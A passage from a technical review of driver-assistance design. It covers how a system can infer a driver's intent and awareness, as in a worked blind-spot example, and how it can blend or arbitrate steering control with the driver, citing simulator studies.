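| Doesn't want the lane | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.0140 | 0.08 |

There is now a 92% probability that the driver wants to change lane, but only a 2% probability that the driver both wants to change lane and knows about the car. A system that calculated only the first probability would have strong grounds for helping with the manoeuvre.

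The same numbers give a rough estimate of informed intent, the chance that the driver would still want to move over now if they knew about the car. Suppose 5% of the unaware drivers would still go ahead if they knew. Adding 5% of the 90% to the 2% who already know gives about 7%, compared with a 92% chance that the driver wants the lane.

Now suppose the driver looked in the mirror two seconds earlier, when the other car was still visible in it. The observation model lowers the chance that the driver is unaware from 70% to 10%, and everything else stays the same.

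| Explanation | After steering, if unaware was 70% likely | After steering, if unaware was 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the lane, unaware of the car | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Wants the lane, aware of the car | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Doesn't want the lane | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The mirror check makes a deliberate decision much more plausible, but the most likely explanation is still that the driver missed the car. Steering is evidence that the driver missed it, because a driver who wants the lane is 16 times as likely to steer when unaware of the car as when aware of it. The chance that the driver is unaware, whether or not they want the lane, rises from 10% before the steering to 49% after it.

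The result depends on the observation model correctly representing what the driver can see in the mirror. If the car was already too close to appear there, the driver learned nothing about it from the glance, and the system should have left the figure at 70%.

### Mistaking ignorance for preference

A system that infers only what people want has to explain their mistakes as preferences. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who doesn't consider that the pedestrian may be unaware of the lane could conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

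They tested this with simulated people walking through mazes. In one case, a person preferred a pink goal to a yellow one but didn't realise that some blocks had passages through them. In two of the three mazes, the pink goal could be reached only through those passages, so the person went to the yellow goal in those two and the pink goal in the third. A model that inferred only preferences confidently inferred that the person preferred yellow. A model that inferred preferences and understanding together correctly inferred a preference for pink. When the researchers showed the same routes to 100 people, their judgements were much closer to the joint model's than to the preference-only model's.

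The same problem arises when a driver misses an exit because a lorry hid the sign. A system that ignores what the driver could see may wrongly infer that the driver doesn't want that exit, and keep assuming this on later journeys.

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) showed that a model that explains a driver's inattention as a preference may not reproduce the driver's behaviour. They simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice, then fitted a standard model that assumed the driver saw everything. The model could explain driving over ice only as random error, a different weighting of future rewards or a liking for ice. Its best imitation drove erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the imitation mostly crossed the first and avoided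 the second.

Their own method estimates how strongly a driver tends to notice or ignore different kinds of object. They tested it on 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company. Each simulated driver took account of only one other vehicle per drive. The method recovered each driver's tendencies from 80 short drives, totalling 12 minutes.

This was a favourable test, because the researchers generated the driving with the same kind of model they then used to interpret it. They also gave the method the drivers' goals, and left inferring goals and attention together for later work. Since attention stayed fixed throughout each drive, the method describes a driver's habits. It could provide a starting estimate of what a driver is likely to miss, but the system would still need current evidence about the car in the blind spot.

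### Mistaken beliefs about the controls

Drivers can also be wrong about how their car will respond. Someone in a hired car may expect stronger brakes than it has, and someone on an icy bend may expect more grip than there is. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a general way to infer such beliefs from behaviour, extending narrower methods from brain-computer interfaces and educational games.

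They assume that people are more likely to choose an action the better its results look to them:

*P(action) = e<sup>Q(action)</sup> / sum of e<sup>Q</sup> over all available actions*

Here *Q* is the value the person expects from the action, given their own beliefs about how the controls work. A rule like this could produce the steering probabilities in the blind-spot example. If a driver can only steer or wait, they steer 80% of the time when steering looks better by 1.4 units and 5% of the time when it looks worse by 2.9.

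People first perform tasks whose goals the system knows, and the system searches for beliefs that would make their actions sensible. It then uses those beliefs to infer what people are trying to do when the goal is unknown, and replaces their input with the action that will have the result they expected.

Twelve people tried this in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the system inferred that their actions would have suited a slower version of the game. With assistance, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

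Applying this kind of help directly in the blind-spot case could be dangerous. The driver expects to end up in the right-hand lane, so a system that delivered the expected result could steer towards the other car. The system can correct for a false belief about the controls by achieving the expected result by other means, but when the false belief is about what is on the road, it has to choose an action that serves the driver's broader goal, such as reaching the exit safely.

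Reddy and colleagues also assume that a person's beliefs about the controls stay the same, which is reasonable for someone who has had some practice. But a driver's awareness of another car can change with one glance, so a system has much less time to infer it.

### Estimating a driver's limits during a takeover

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of drivers just after they take over from automation. The model represents the driver as a POMDP with three human limits and updates its estimate of the driver several times a second.

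The first is error in judging distance. The modelled driver's estimate of the distance to each vehicle is the true distance plus random error, whose typical size at distance *r* is:

*σ(r) = min(√(σ<sub>0</sub>² + (kr)²), σ<sub>max</sub>)*

Here *σ<sub>0</sub>* is the error at close range and *σ<sub>max</sub>* is the largest error allowed. The researchers set *k* so that the error reaches *σ<sub>max</sub>* at 150 metres. With *σ<sub>0</sub>* at 0.5 metres and *σ<sub>max</sub>* at 5 metres, the typical error is about 0.8 metres at a distance of 20 metres and 2.1 metres at a distance of 60 metres. The modelled driver combines successive estimates, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

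The model also includes looming aversion, the tendency to treat something that is growing quickly in view as an urgent threat. When the car is closing on the vehicle ahead, the modelled driver receives a penalty:

*−c × tanh(1/τ)*

*τ* is the driver's estimate of the time left before contact, *c* is the driver's sensitivity to looming, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If *c* is 10, the penalty is 1.0 when contact is 10 seconds away and 4.6 when it is 2 seconds away. Finally, the model delays every steering or pedal action by up to 2 seconds.

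The researchers trained the modelled driver in simulated traffic with many combinations of these limits. To fit the model to a real driver, they use a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses and favours the ones that best match the evidence:

1. The system starts with 20 guesses, each a set of values for *σ<sub>0</sub>*, *σ<sub>max</sub>*, *c* and the delay.
2. It simulates the last half-second of driving with each guess.
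3. It gives more weight to guesses whose simulated path is close to the real one, and when a few guesses hold most of the weight, it replaces the poor ones with copies of the better ones.
4. It changes each guess slightly at random, because the driver's state may be changing, and repeats the process with new data.
5. It uses the weighted average to simulate the next three seconds and flags any collision.

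For the evaluation, 41 drivers aged 20 to 35 each made 32 takeovers, 1,312 in all, in a simulator built around a real car's cabin. They approached roadworks in the left lane of a motorway at 100 km/h and had to move right. Before some takeovers they had been watching a video, reading or playing a phone game. The researchers tested the model on 200 of the takeovers that ended in a collision.

| Method | Warned at least 0.5 s before | At least 1 s before | At least 2 s before |
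|---|---|---|---|
| Model that adapts to the driver | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Model of a driver without these limits | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Assumption that every vehicle keeps its speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

The adaptive model still missed 10.5% of collisions at the shortest lead time and 41.5% at two seconds. More seriously, every test case ended in a collision, so the results include no false-alarm rate, and a system that always predicted a collision would have scored 100%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting to each driver. A modelled driver who misjudges distances and reacts late will crash more often even without that adaptation, so the adaptive model would need to be compared with one that has the same limits but keeps them fixed.

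Sun and colleagues used eye-tracking to check whether the estimated limits reflected what was happening to the driver. For the two distance-error values, on average more than 75% of the periods with unusually high estimates overlapped with a period of unusual eye movement. About half of the unusual eye-movement periods had no matching change in the estimates. The matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because some would have occurred by chance. Any overlap counted, and the broad definition of unusual eye movement included the top 25% and bottom 10% of values for gaze spread.

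One episode closely resembles the blind-spot case. A driver took over, braked, moved right to avoid the roadworks and hit a car approaching from behind in that lane. The model predicted the collision 2.6 seconds beforehand, 0.8 seconds earlier than the version without human limits did. Its estimates of close-range error and delay were rising at about that time. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the driver hadn't accurately registered the car behind.

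However, the model can't represent that driver's belief directly. The modelled driver always knows that the other car is there and only misjudges its distance, typically by no more than 5 metres. The error depends on how far away the car is, not on whether a pillar hides it or whether the driver has looked. A driver who doesn't know the car exists can therefore appear only as one with poor distance judgement or slow reactions. The model also assumes that every driver has the same goal, to make progress at about 100 km/h without crashing or leaving the road, so it infers only the driver's limits, which is part of the joint problem.

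### Beliefs about what other drivers will do

In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), the modelled driver also has beliefs about how other people will drive. Active inference is a theory that people act to avoid surprising or unwanted outcomes and to reduce their uncertainty. For a driver, an unwanted outcome could be a collision, a harsh swerve or leaving the lane.

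The modelled driver considers many possibilities for where another vehicle is and what it might do, and favours those in which the other driver obeys traffic rules. The modelled driver judges the motion of a vehicle ahead from the growth of that vehicle's image, and can't detect growth below a threshold. When events go against the modelled driver's plan, the evidence builds up until the modelled driver looks for a new one.

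In one simulation, the car in front braked suddenly. The modelled driver responded in 1.4 seconds, taking 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to gather enough evidence to change plan, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human data from two situations, one where a vehicle ahead braked and one where an oncoming vehicle crossed into the driver's lane. They then tested it unchanged on a third, where a vehicle turned into the driver's path from the right without giving way. The model reproduced the main pattern of human crashes and escapes, and its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's. When the researchers removed the assumption that others would obey the rules, the simulated driver reacted earlier and avoided nearly every collision at the junction. A driver may therefore react late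 because of a reasonable but wrong belief about another road user, even one they have seen clearly.

Schumann and colleagues list several gaps in the model's account of perception. Its treatment of looming applies only to objects straight ahead, so it needs other measures for a pedestrian stepping in from the side. The model leaves out weather, lighting and glare, and doesn't distinguish sharp central vision from peripheral vision. It also needs a better way to handle several road users hidden behind objects or outside the driver's view. In the harder version of the junction test, about 10% of the human drivers crashed without any noticeable reaction, and these are the drivers an assistance system most needs to recognise. The researchers suggest this may reflect distraction, which the model doesn't include.

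The model also only predicts behaviour from beliefs. To use it for assistance, engineers would have to do the reverse and find which beliefs best explain a particular driver's behaviour.

### Why the same action can have several explanations

Running a driver model in reverse can give more than one answer. If a driver brakes 1.4 seconds after the car in front, the delay may come from slow perception, reluctance to change plan or slow foot movement. These explanations can fit the observed braking equally well, in which case the system can't determine from that data which is right. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem.

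In the blind-spot example, the system can confuse a cautious driver who missed the car with a bold driver who saw it. The earlier calculation assumed that a driver who knows about the car steers anyway with probability 0.05. For a bolder driver, the probability might be 0.2. After the same mirror check and steering, the chance that the driver wants the lane and knows about the car would then be 59% instead of 26%. The system therefore has to estimate how much risk this driver usually accepts, using earlier driving in which it was also uncertain what the driver had seen.

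In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) separate a person into a set of preferences and a "planner", which turns those preferences into actions and includes any false beliefs and errors of reasoning. They proved that if the planner can be anything, even perfect knowledge of what someone would do in every situation is compatible with any preferences. A driver who reliably takes a particular exit may want to take it and plan well, or may want to miss it and plan so badly that they reliably take it anyway.

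Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't identify what the person wants, because an explanation with the opposite preferences is about as simple as the sensible one, and some absurd explanations are simpler. A system needs assumptions about people that it can't get from watching them.

Driver models avoid the most extreme version of the problem by assuming that drivers act fairly sensibly on their beliefs and don't want to crash. These assumptions are reasonable but still leave several plausible combinations of goal and belief. Reddy and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their own method. If people perform only one task, anything they do is consistent with their expecting every action to succeed. The researchers reduced the problem by using several tasks with different goals and by assuming that people's beliefs are close to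 reality. In their comparison, a method that estimated goals and beliefs at the same time did much worse than theirs.

Some beliefs are also hard to infer because they have little effect on behaviour. In Banerjee and colleagues' simpler simulations, the tendency to ignore parked cars was the hardest to estimate. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that simulated drivers usually took account of parked cars however strong this tendency was, so it seldom affected how they drove.

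### Evidence that separates the explanations

More steering data may not help, because the driver would steer much the same way under each of the competing explanations. The system needs evidence that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under another. Gaze is the least intrusive source of such evidence. A look over the shoulder at the other car makes it less likely that the driver is unaware of it, though the system has to allow for tracking errors and for drivers who look without noticing.

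A question is better suited to finding out the driver's goal. If the system asks on a quiet stretch of road whether the driver is taking the next exit, a "yes" might raise the chance that the driver wants the lane from 30% to 90%. In the mirror-check example, the chance that the driver steered for some other reason would then fall from 27% to 2%. The answer wouldn't help the system tell whether the driver had seen the car, because it would make both explanations, aware and unaware, more likely in the same proportion. Asking "Have you seen the car on your right?" would alert the driver to it, so a "yes" might mean only that the driver had just looked.

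*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in a takeover. A car nearing roadworks prompts a driver who is watching a film to check the road. The driver looks up briefly and claims to be ready. The driver may have understood the situation or may only be doing as asked, and the answer may show trust in the car rather than an ability to take over. Feng argues that a question is worthwhile only if its benefit to the driving decision outweighs the attention and time it takes. Once a driver has started to steer into an occupied lane, there may be no time for an answer.

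A warning can work faster because the driver's next movement serves as the reply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the system warns the driver about the car after the driver has checked the mirror and begun steering. A driver who was unaware of the car stops steering with probability 0.8, compared with 0.1 for a driver who already knew about it or is steering for another reason.

| Explanation | Before the warning | If the driver stops steering | If the driver continues |
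|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the lane, was unaware of the car | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Wants the lane, was aware of the car | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Doesn't want the lane | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

The warning also tells the driver about the car they didn't know was there. If the driver takes it in, their next action reveals their informed intent much more directly than any calculation of what they would do if they knew about the car.

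*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes an automated vehicle that chose its movements partly to reveal another driver's preferences and way of thinking. In driving simulations, it did better overall than one that only watched. The study assumed that the other driver's way of thinking stayed the same. Real drivers may change their behaviour in response to repeated tests, for instance by learning to ignore a warning that usually gives them no new information. Continuing to steer after a warning would then be weaker evidence that the driver had knowingly accepted the gap.

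## Dividing control between driver and system

Even with a good estimate of what the driver wants and believes, an assistance system needs a rule for combining its steering command with the driver's. It can warn the driver without steering, blend the two commands, push on the steering wheel, or take turns steering with the driver.

### Blending two commands

Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, blend a person's commands with a robot's using a weighted sum. For a car, the same formula is:

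*u = w × u<sub>system</sub> + (1 − w) × u<sub>driver</sub>*

Here *u* is the command the car carries out, and *w* is the system's control authority, from 0 to 1. A system that only gives warnings keeps *w* at 0, and a switching system sets *w* to either 0 or 1.

Suppose the driver in the blind-spot case steers 10 degrees to the right, while the system commands 4 degrees to the left to bring the car back to the middle of its lane.

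| System's authority (*w*) | Steering the car carries out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10° right |
| 0.3 | 5.8° right |
| 0.5 | 3° right |
| 0.8 | 1.2° left |
| 1 | 4° left |

The car keeps steering towards the other vehicle until *w* passes 0.71, so an equal split of control only slows its drift into the occupied lane.

Some designs add the two commands together without weights. Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, do this for speed while a driver tries to enter a gap between two vehicles. They argue that this preserves the driver's authority. But if the driver accelerates and the system brakes equally hard, the commands cancel, so the system's command has to be limited in some other way. In simulations using recorded traffic, their second controller, which penalizes intervention, intervened less and gave a more comfortable ride than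 their first, but was less effective at smoothing traffic and shortening lane changes. Their driver model switches between low and high task difficulty, but neither state indicates whether the driver has seen the vehicle behind the gap.

### Switching or sharing

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debate sharing and switching control in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. They consider pitfalls of automation, including loss of awareness and loss of skill. Sharing control is meant to keep the driver involved.

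George and colleagues compared the two arrangements in their simulated overtaking task, where the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Each of the 24 drivers made four trips with haptic shared control, in which the driver and the system both push on the wheel, and four with traded control, in which a light touch switched the system's steering off. With haptic shared control, drivers reacted sooner (by 1.33 standard deviations), used less peak force (0.57) and kept a longer time to collision (0.35). The amount of opposing force did not clearly differ.

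Part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. They counted a reaction under haptic shared control when the driver's force began to oppose the system's, and under traded control when authority changed. The longer time to collision doesn't depend on that choice, so it is better evidence for shared control. But both systems were deliberately simple, and the researchers had told drivers that the automation might cause collisions.

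### How forces on the wheel combine

In haptic shared control, the steering wheel itself combines the two commands, and the driver can feel the result. The process has four steps:

1. The system chooses a target path, such as the middle of the lane or a smooth curve into the next one.
2. It compares the car's position and direction with that path and calculates a guidance torque, the turning force that a motor applies to the wheel.
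3. The driver's arms resist or go along with this torque. They act somewhat like a spring, which becomes stiffer when the driver tenses their muscles.
4. The wheel moves towards the angle at which the torques balance.

Wang, Suga and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement*, calculated the guidance torque as:

*T = g(a<sub>1</sub>e + a<sub>2</sub>φ)*

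Here *e* is the sideways distance between the car and the target path at a point 0.3 seconds ahead, and *φ* is the difference in direction between them at a point 0.7 seconds ahead. At the experiment's speed of 50 km/h, these points were about 4 and 10 metres away. The constants *a<sub>1</sub>* and *a<sub>2</sub>* set how much each error counts, and *g* sets the overall strength of the guidance. The researchers limited the torque to 5 newton-metres, so drivers could overpower it.

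The third and fourth steps are easiest to see in a model by Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, which treats the driver and the system as two springs, each pulling the wheel towards a preferred angle. If the wheel is still and the road exerts no force on it, their equations imply that it settles at:

*θ = (S<sub>driver</sub> × θ<sub>driver</sub> + S<sub>system</sub> × θ<sub>system</sub>) / (S<sub>driver</sub> + S<sub>system</sub>)*

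*S* is stiffness and *θ* is an angle. Suppose the driver's target wheel angle is 20 degrees to the right and the system's is 0. If they are equally stiff, the wheel settles at 10 degrees. If the driver is four times as stiff, it settles at 16 degrees, and if the system is four times as stiff, at 4 degrees. This is the blending formula again, with the system's authority equal to its share of the total stiffness. Here, though, the driver can change the shares at any moment by tensing or relaxing their arms.

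Averaging can also turn two safe plans into a dangerous one. Izadi and Ghasemi simulated a driver and a system that had both detected an obstacle but planned to pass it on opposite sides. The driver's planned steering angle peaked at 57 degrees one way and the system's at 52 degrees the other. With equal stiffness, their torques nearly cancelled and the wheel stayed almost straight, although either plan alone would have steered around the obstacle.

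These forces can help when the system's path is good. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes an experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it 15.2% of the time with haptic shared control and 21.2% without. It also describes an experiment by Tsoi and colleagues in which lane-keeping forces made drivers push harder at the start of a lane change, although they still felt comfortable and in control. Drivers who feel resistance at the start of ordinary lane changes may learn to push through it, even when it is due to a car in the blind spot.

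### Judging who is leading

A system can set its authority by comparing its own effort with the driver's. In *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama, 2015), the system multiplies each party's torque by the car's sideways speed and averages the product over a short period. The average is positive if that party is pushing in the direction the car is moving sideways, and negative if it is pushing the other way.

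| Driver pushes | System pushes | What the system infers |
|---|---|---|
| With the movement | With the movement | The driver is leading and they agree |
| With the movement | Against it | The driver is leading and they disagree |
| Against it | With the movement | The system is leading, and the driver may be resisting or following |
| Against it | Against it | Neither is actively steering |

The third case is ambiguous because a sensor on the wheel can't separate the force of the driver's muscles from the passive resistance of their arms.

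If the driver is leading and disagrees with the system, the system weakens its guidance. Once the guidance has fallen to 30% of its normal strength, the system infers that the driver wants to change lane. It then makes the middle of the next lane its new target and helps the driver complete the manoeuvre.

Nishimura and colleagues tested the new method in two simulator scenarios, each with five men aged 22 or 23. Without assistance, drivers were typically about 0.34 metres from the middle of the lane on straight stretches. With the new method, this distance fell to 0.22 metres in one scenario and 0.19 in the other. With a simpler system, which changed its target when the car was less than 1.5 seconds from crossing the line, the distances were 0.11 and 0.19 metres. The new method's main advantage was that its forces changed more smoothly during lane changes.

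In the blind-spot case, this method could make matters worse. The driver pushes right, the system resists and the car starts to move over. The system classifies this as a disagreement in which the driver is leading, so it weakens its guidance and then starts steering towards the middle of the occupied lane. The method has correctly inferred that the driver wants to change lane, but it does not check whether the new lane is empty or whether the driver knows what is in it.

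### Yielding to a stiff arm or a firm grip

Izadi and Ghasemi's controller adjusts its own stiffness to suit the driver's. When the driver's arms are stiff, it reduces the opposing torque and lets the wheel follow the driver. When the driver's arms are slack, it stiffens and steers towards its own target, even if this increases the conflict. In simulations of the obstacle case, the wheel followed the driver's plan when the driver was stiff and moved closer to the system's when the driver was slack. The simulations gave the controller the driver's stiffness and intended angle, which a real system would have to estimate. The simulated driver had also always detected the obstacle.

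Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea with ten young men, who wore an armband that measured forearm muscle activity as a sign of grip strength. The men steered through a double lane change marked by cones in a simulator, with five kinds of guidance. The table shows their average distance from the middle of the lane after the first lane change and their typical torque on the wheel.

| Guidance | Distance from middle of lane | Driver's torque |
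|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 1.10 N·m |
| Fixed, normal | 0.40 m | 0.79 N·m |
| Fixed, strong | 0.34 m | 0.60 N·m |
| Weakens as grip tightens | 0.28 m | 0.66 N·m |
| Strengthens as grip tightens | 0.41 m | 0.88 N·m |

Guidance that weakened as the driver's grip tightened gave the smallest error, but this is only weak evidence that adapting to grip helps. Drivers used only about 8% of their maximum grip in every condition, so the guidance that weakened with grip typically ran at about 92% of full strength, and the guidance that strengthened with grip at about 8%. The experiment therefore mostly compared strong and weak guidance, and the error with weakening guidance did not differ statistically significantly from the error with fixed strong guidance.

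A system can also base its authority on the driver's skill. In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a simulator that teaches people to steer around a racetrack. At the highest level of assistance, the motor cancels the learner's torque and steers by itself. As the learner improves, the simulator reduces the assistance from one run to the next, until the learner feels only the forces from the road. People trained this way drove better and more consistently than those who practised alone or always had full assistance. Adjusting assistance between runs is too slow to track whether a driver is aware of a nearby car.

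### Inferring a racing driver's objective

*Dreaming to Assist* (DeCastro, Silva and colleagues, 2024) presents Dream2Assist, a system for racing that infers what the driver is trying to do and then chooses how to help. In one set of tests, the driver wanted either to overtake an opponent or to stay behind, and in the other, to keep to the opponent's left or right. The system adds its own steering and acceleration to the driver's. During training, it receives rewards for making progress and serving the inferred objective, and penalties for collisions and large interventions.

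The researchers tested the assistant with simulated drivers of limited skill on a straight section of track and on one with sharp bends. Each driver had one of four objectives. On average, drivers got further along the track with the assistant in seven of the eight combinations of section and objective. On the section with bends, an otherwise similar assistant that did not infer objectives reduced the progress of both the drivers trying to overtake and those trying to stay behind.

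The researchers also scored how well each driver met their own objective, separately from how far the driver got. This score rose in four of the eight cases and fell in the other four, though results varied widely between drivers. Collisions increased in three cases and decreased in three. The tests therefore support the idea that knowing the objective helps an assistant improve progress, but they don't show that Dream2Assist reliably helps drivers meet the objective it infers. The simulated drivers kept the same objective throughout each run, and the researchers didn't test a driver who had overlooked a vehicle that the assistant had detected.

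### Where awareness should enter

A firm grip or a hard push shows that the driver is committed to an action, but not what the driver knows. A driver who has checked the mirror and wrongly believes the lane is empty may steer as firmly as one who has seen the other car and judged the gap safe. A system that yields to force will therefore also yield to a confident driver who has missed something. A slack grip is ambiguous too, because the driver may be inattentive or may agree with the system.

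The system's authority could instead depend on danger alone. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier design that intervenes only when the driver's car is about to break a safety constraint on changing lanes. This could stop a driver who hasn't noticed another car, but it would resist just as strongly if the driver had seen the other car and accepted the gap. The system needs an estimate of the driver's awareness to treat these two cases differently.

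The system could set its own stiffness using its estimate of what the driver wants and has seen. Suppose the driver wants to turn the wheel 20 degrees to the right with a stiffness of 1, and the system wants to keep it straight. A system that yields to a stiff driver might lower its own stiffness to 0.25, which lets the wheel turn 16 degrees whether or not the driver has seen the car. A system that accounts for what the driver has seen might set its stiffness to 3 times the probability that the driver wants to move into the lane and has missed the car. The first two probabilities below come from the earlier blind-spot example, and the other figures are invented.

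| Evidence about the driver | Probability that the driver wants the lane and has missed the car | System's stiffness | Wheel angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful mirror check | 90% | 2.7 | 5.4° right |
| Mirror check while the car was visible | 47% | 1.41 | 8.3° right |
| Clear look over the shoulder at the car | 5% | 0.15 | 17.4° right |

Even in the first row, the wheel turns towards the occupied lane. The resistance gives the system time to warn the driver, who may otherwise think the system is only keeping to the middle of the lane. If the driver keeps pushing after the warning, the system can raise its estimate that the driver knows about the car in that lane and reduce its resistance, subject to separate rules on overriding.

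The best awareness model discussed earlier was right about only 72% of road users in a simulator, so control should shift gradually between driver and system as the awareness estimate changes. If the system switched fully on or off at a fixed threshold, small errors in the estimate would cause large errors in steering.

### Asking the driver to confirm

A system can propose a manoeuvre and wait for the driver to confirm it, instead of inferring that the driver wants it. In *Shift the gaze*, Illgner, Miličić and Baumann cite a finding that drivers who confirmed lane changes on a touchscreen monitored the road less than those who confirmed with a natural action such as steering. They therefore looked for a signal in drivers' normal eye movements. Before entering a roundabout, for example, a driver checks for traffic and then looks along the path they intend to take.

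Researchers tested 124 BMW employees in a moving simulator of a car with Level 2 assistance. One version of the system waited for drivers to confirm manoeuvres with the accelerator or a button. The other began them once the driver had looked in the required directions and the road seemed clear. An experimenter judged when these conditions were met and triggered the manoeuvre. The researchers tracked the eyes of 54 participants.

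Drivers shifted their gaze towards the planned path around the start of a manoeuvre, whether they confirmed the manoeuvre themselves or only supervised. At one roundabout, the car was made to start entering when another vehicle had right of way. The share of drivers looking along the path fell by 6.6 percentage points per second there, whereas it rose by 6.5 points per second in situations where drivers wanted to proceed.

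The change in gaze was much more informative than where drivers looked on average. Over the eight seconds around the start, drivers looked along the path 57.7% of the time when they wanted to proceed and 55.3% when they didn't. Some of the fall at the roundabout may have come after the car began to move, when drivers looked at the vehicle they might hit, which would be too late to help a system decide whether to start.

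When drivers supervised the automatic version, 29 of 30 looked along the path for at least 0.2 seconds within a second of the start. This glance is therefore common when drivers want to go, but a designer also needs to know how often it occurs when they don't. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) describes the same difficulty with robots that people direct by looking at objects, where rules are needed to keep every fixation from becoming a command. The problem could be worse in a car, because drivers spend so much time looking along their path anyway.

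Confirmation by gaze also shows that a driver is willing to proceed, but not that they are aware of the traffic around them. A driver who has missed a cyclist may look along the path just as readily as one who knows the way is clear. Requiring drivers to first glance towards possible traffic reduces this risk, but they can still look at something without noticing it.

Making it easy for drivers to refuse a manoeuvre can limit the harm from a mistaken confirmation. In half of the groups studied by Illgner and colleagues, drivers could brake without switching the assistance off. They braked in 25.3% of potentially hazardous situations, compared with 16.5% for drivers whose braking switched it off. Illgner and colleagues conclude that this option is particularly helpful in the version that proceeds automatically, where the figures were 24.6% and 12.9%. However, their direct test found no significant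 difference in benefit between the two versions. They have not yet tested a system that starts a manoeuvre in response to the gaze shift itself.

### Allowing for what the system can do

Even if a system knows what a person wants, it may not be able to do it well. Du and colleagues studied this with a robot arm that people controlled by hand to move and stack small objects. One AI model inferred the task and another generated the robot's movements. The robot's authority was:

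*w = σ(5(αβ − 0.4) − δ)*

Here *α* is confidence in the inferred task, *β* is confidence that the robot can carry it out, and *δ* measures how far the person's and the robot's movements disagree, from 0 to 1. The function *σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)* turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If *δ* is 0 and *α* is 0.9, the robot gets 89% of the authority when *β* is 0.9 and 25% when *β* is 0.2. A rule that used only *α* would give it 92% in both cases.

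To estimate *β*, the system generates several possible movements for the same situation. If they are smooth and similar to one another, its confidence is high. Twelve people tried four arrangements, completing 48 trials with each:

| Arrangement | Success overall | Success with unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 83% | 71% |
| Equal blending | 10% | 0% |
| Authority from confidence in the task | 44% | 25% |
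| Authority from confidence in the task and in the robot's ability | 92% | 83% |

Two of the three kinds of assistance were much worse than no assistance. The authority rules in the last two rows differed only in whether they included the robot's ability, so the result is strong evidence that ability matters. The advantage over people working alone is less certain. It amounts to four trials out of 48, and everyone worked alone first, so they had more practice when they used the assistance.

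In a car, a system could reduce its authority when glare blinds a camera or snow covers the lane markings. But checking whether its planned movements match would not reveal every weakness. If the sensors have missed a motorcyclist, all the plans may follow the same smooth path through the rider. The system would then have high confidence in its own ability when it most needs to yield to the driver. An unexplained swerve by the driver should therefore lower that confidence.

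## When driver and system override each other

An override occurs when the driver or the system makes its command prevail over the other's. A driver overrides lane keeping assistance by turning the wheel harder than its motor resists. Automatic emergency braking overrides a driver who is holding a steady speed. Either can prevent a crash or cause one, depending largely on whether the driver or the system has detected the hazard.

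### Who has noticed the hazard

| Who has noticed the hazard | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the driver | A motorcyclist whom the sensors have missed | The driver's steering prevails at once |
| Only the system | A car in the driver's blind spot | The system warns the driver and resists the lane change until the driver has had time to take in the warning |
| Both | A stationary van ahead, which the driver means to steer around and the system means to brake for | The driver chooses between the safe responses, and the system helps with the chosen one |
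| Neither | A child behind a parked van | No override can help, so safety depends on the speed and distance already chosen |

The system often can't tell why a driver's steering conflicts with its sensor readings, because it doesn't know whether the sensors are right or what the driver has seen. When a driver steers towards a car that the sensors report, the driver may have missed the car or accepted the gap, or the reported car may be a radar reflection from a crash barrier. When a driver swerves and the sensors report nothing, the hazard may be real, or the driver may have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle.

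The driver has a similar problem. A tug at the wheel feels much the same whether the system has detected a car or misread a lane marking, so the driver may not know whether to give way to it.

When the driver and the system have both noticed a hazard, the system's action can be technically correct but still unwelcome. Kass reports in *Unnecessary alarms* that about half of the alarms from conventional forward-collision systems in studies of everyday driving were unnecessary. An unneeded override interferes more than an unneeded alarm, which only takes some of the driver's attention, because the override changes where the car goes.

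### Disagreeing about the manoeuvre or the path

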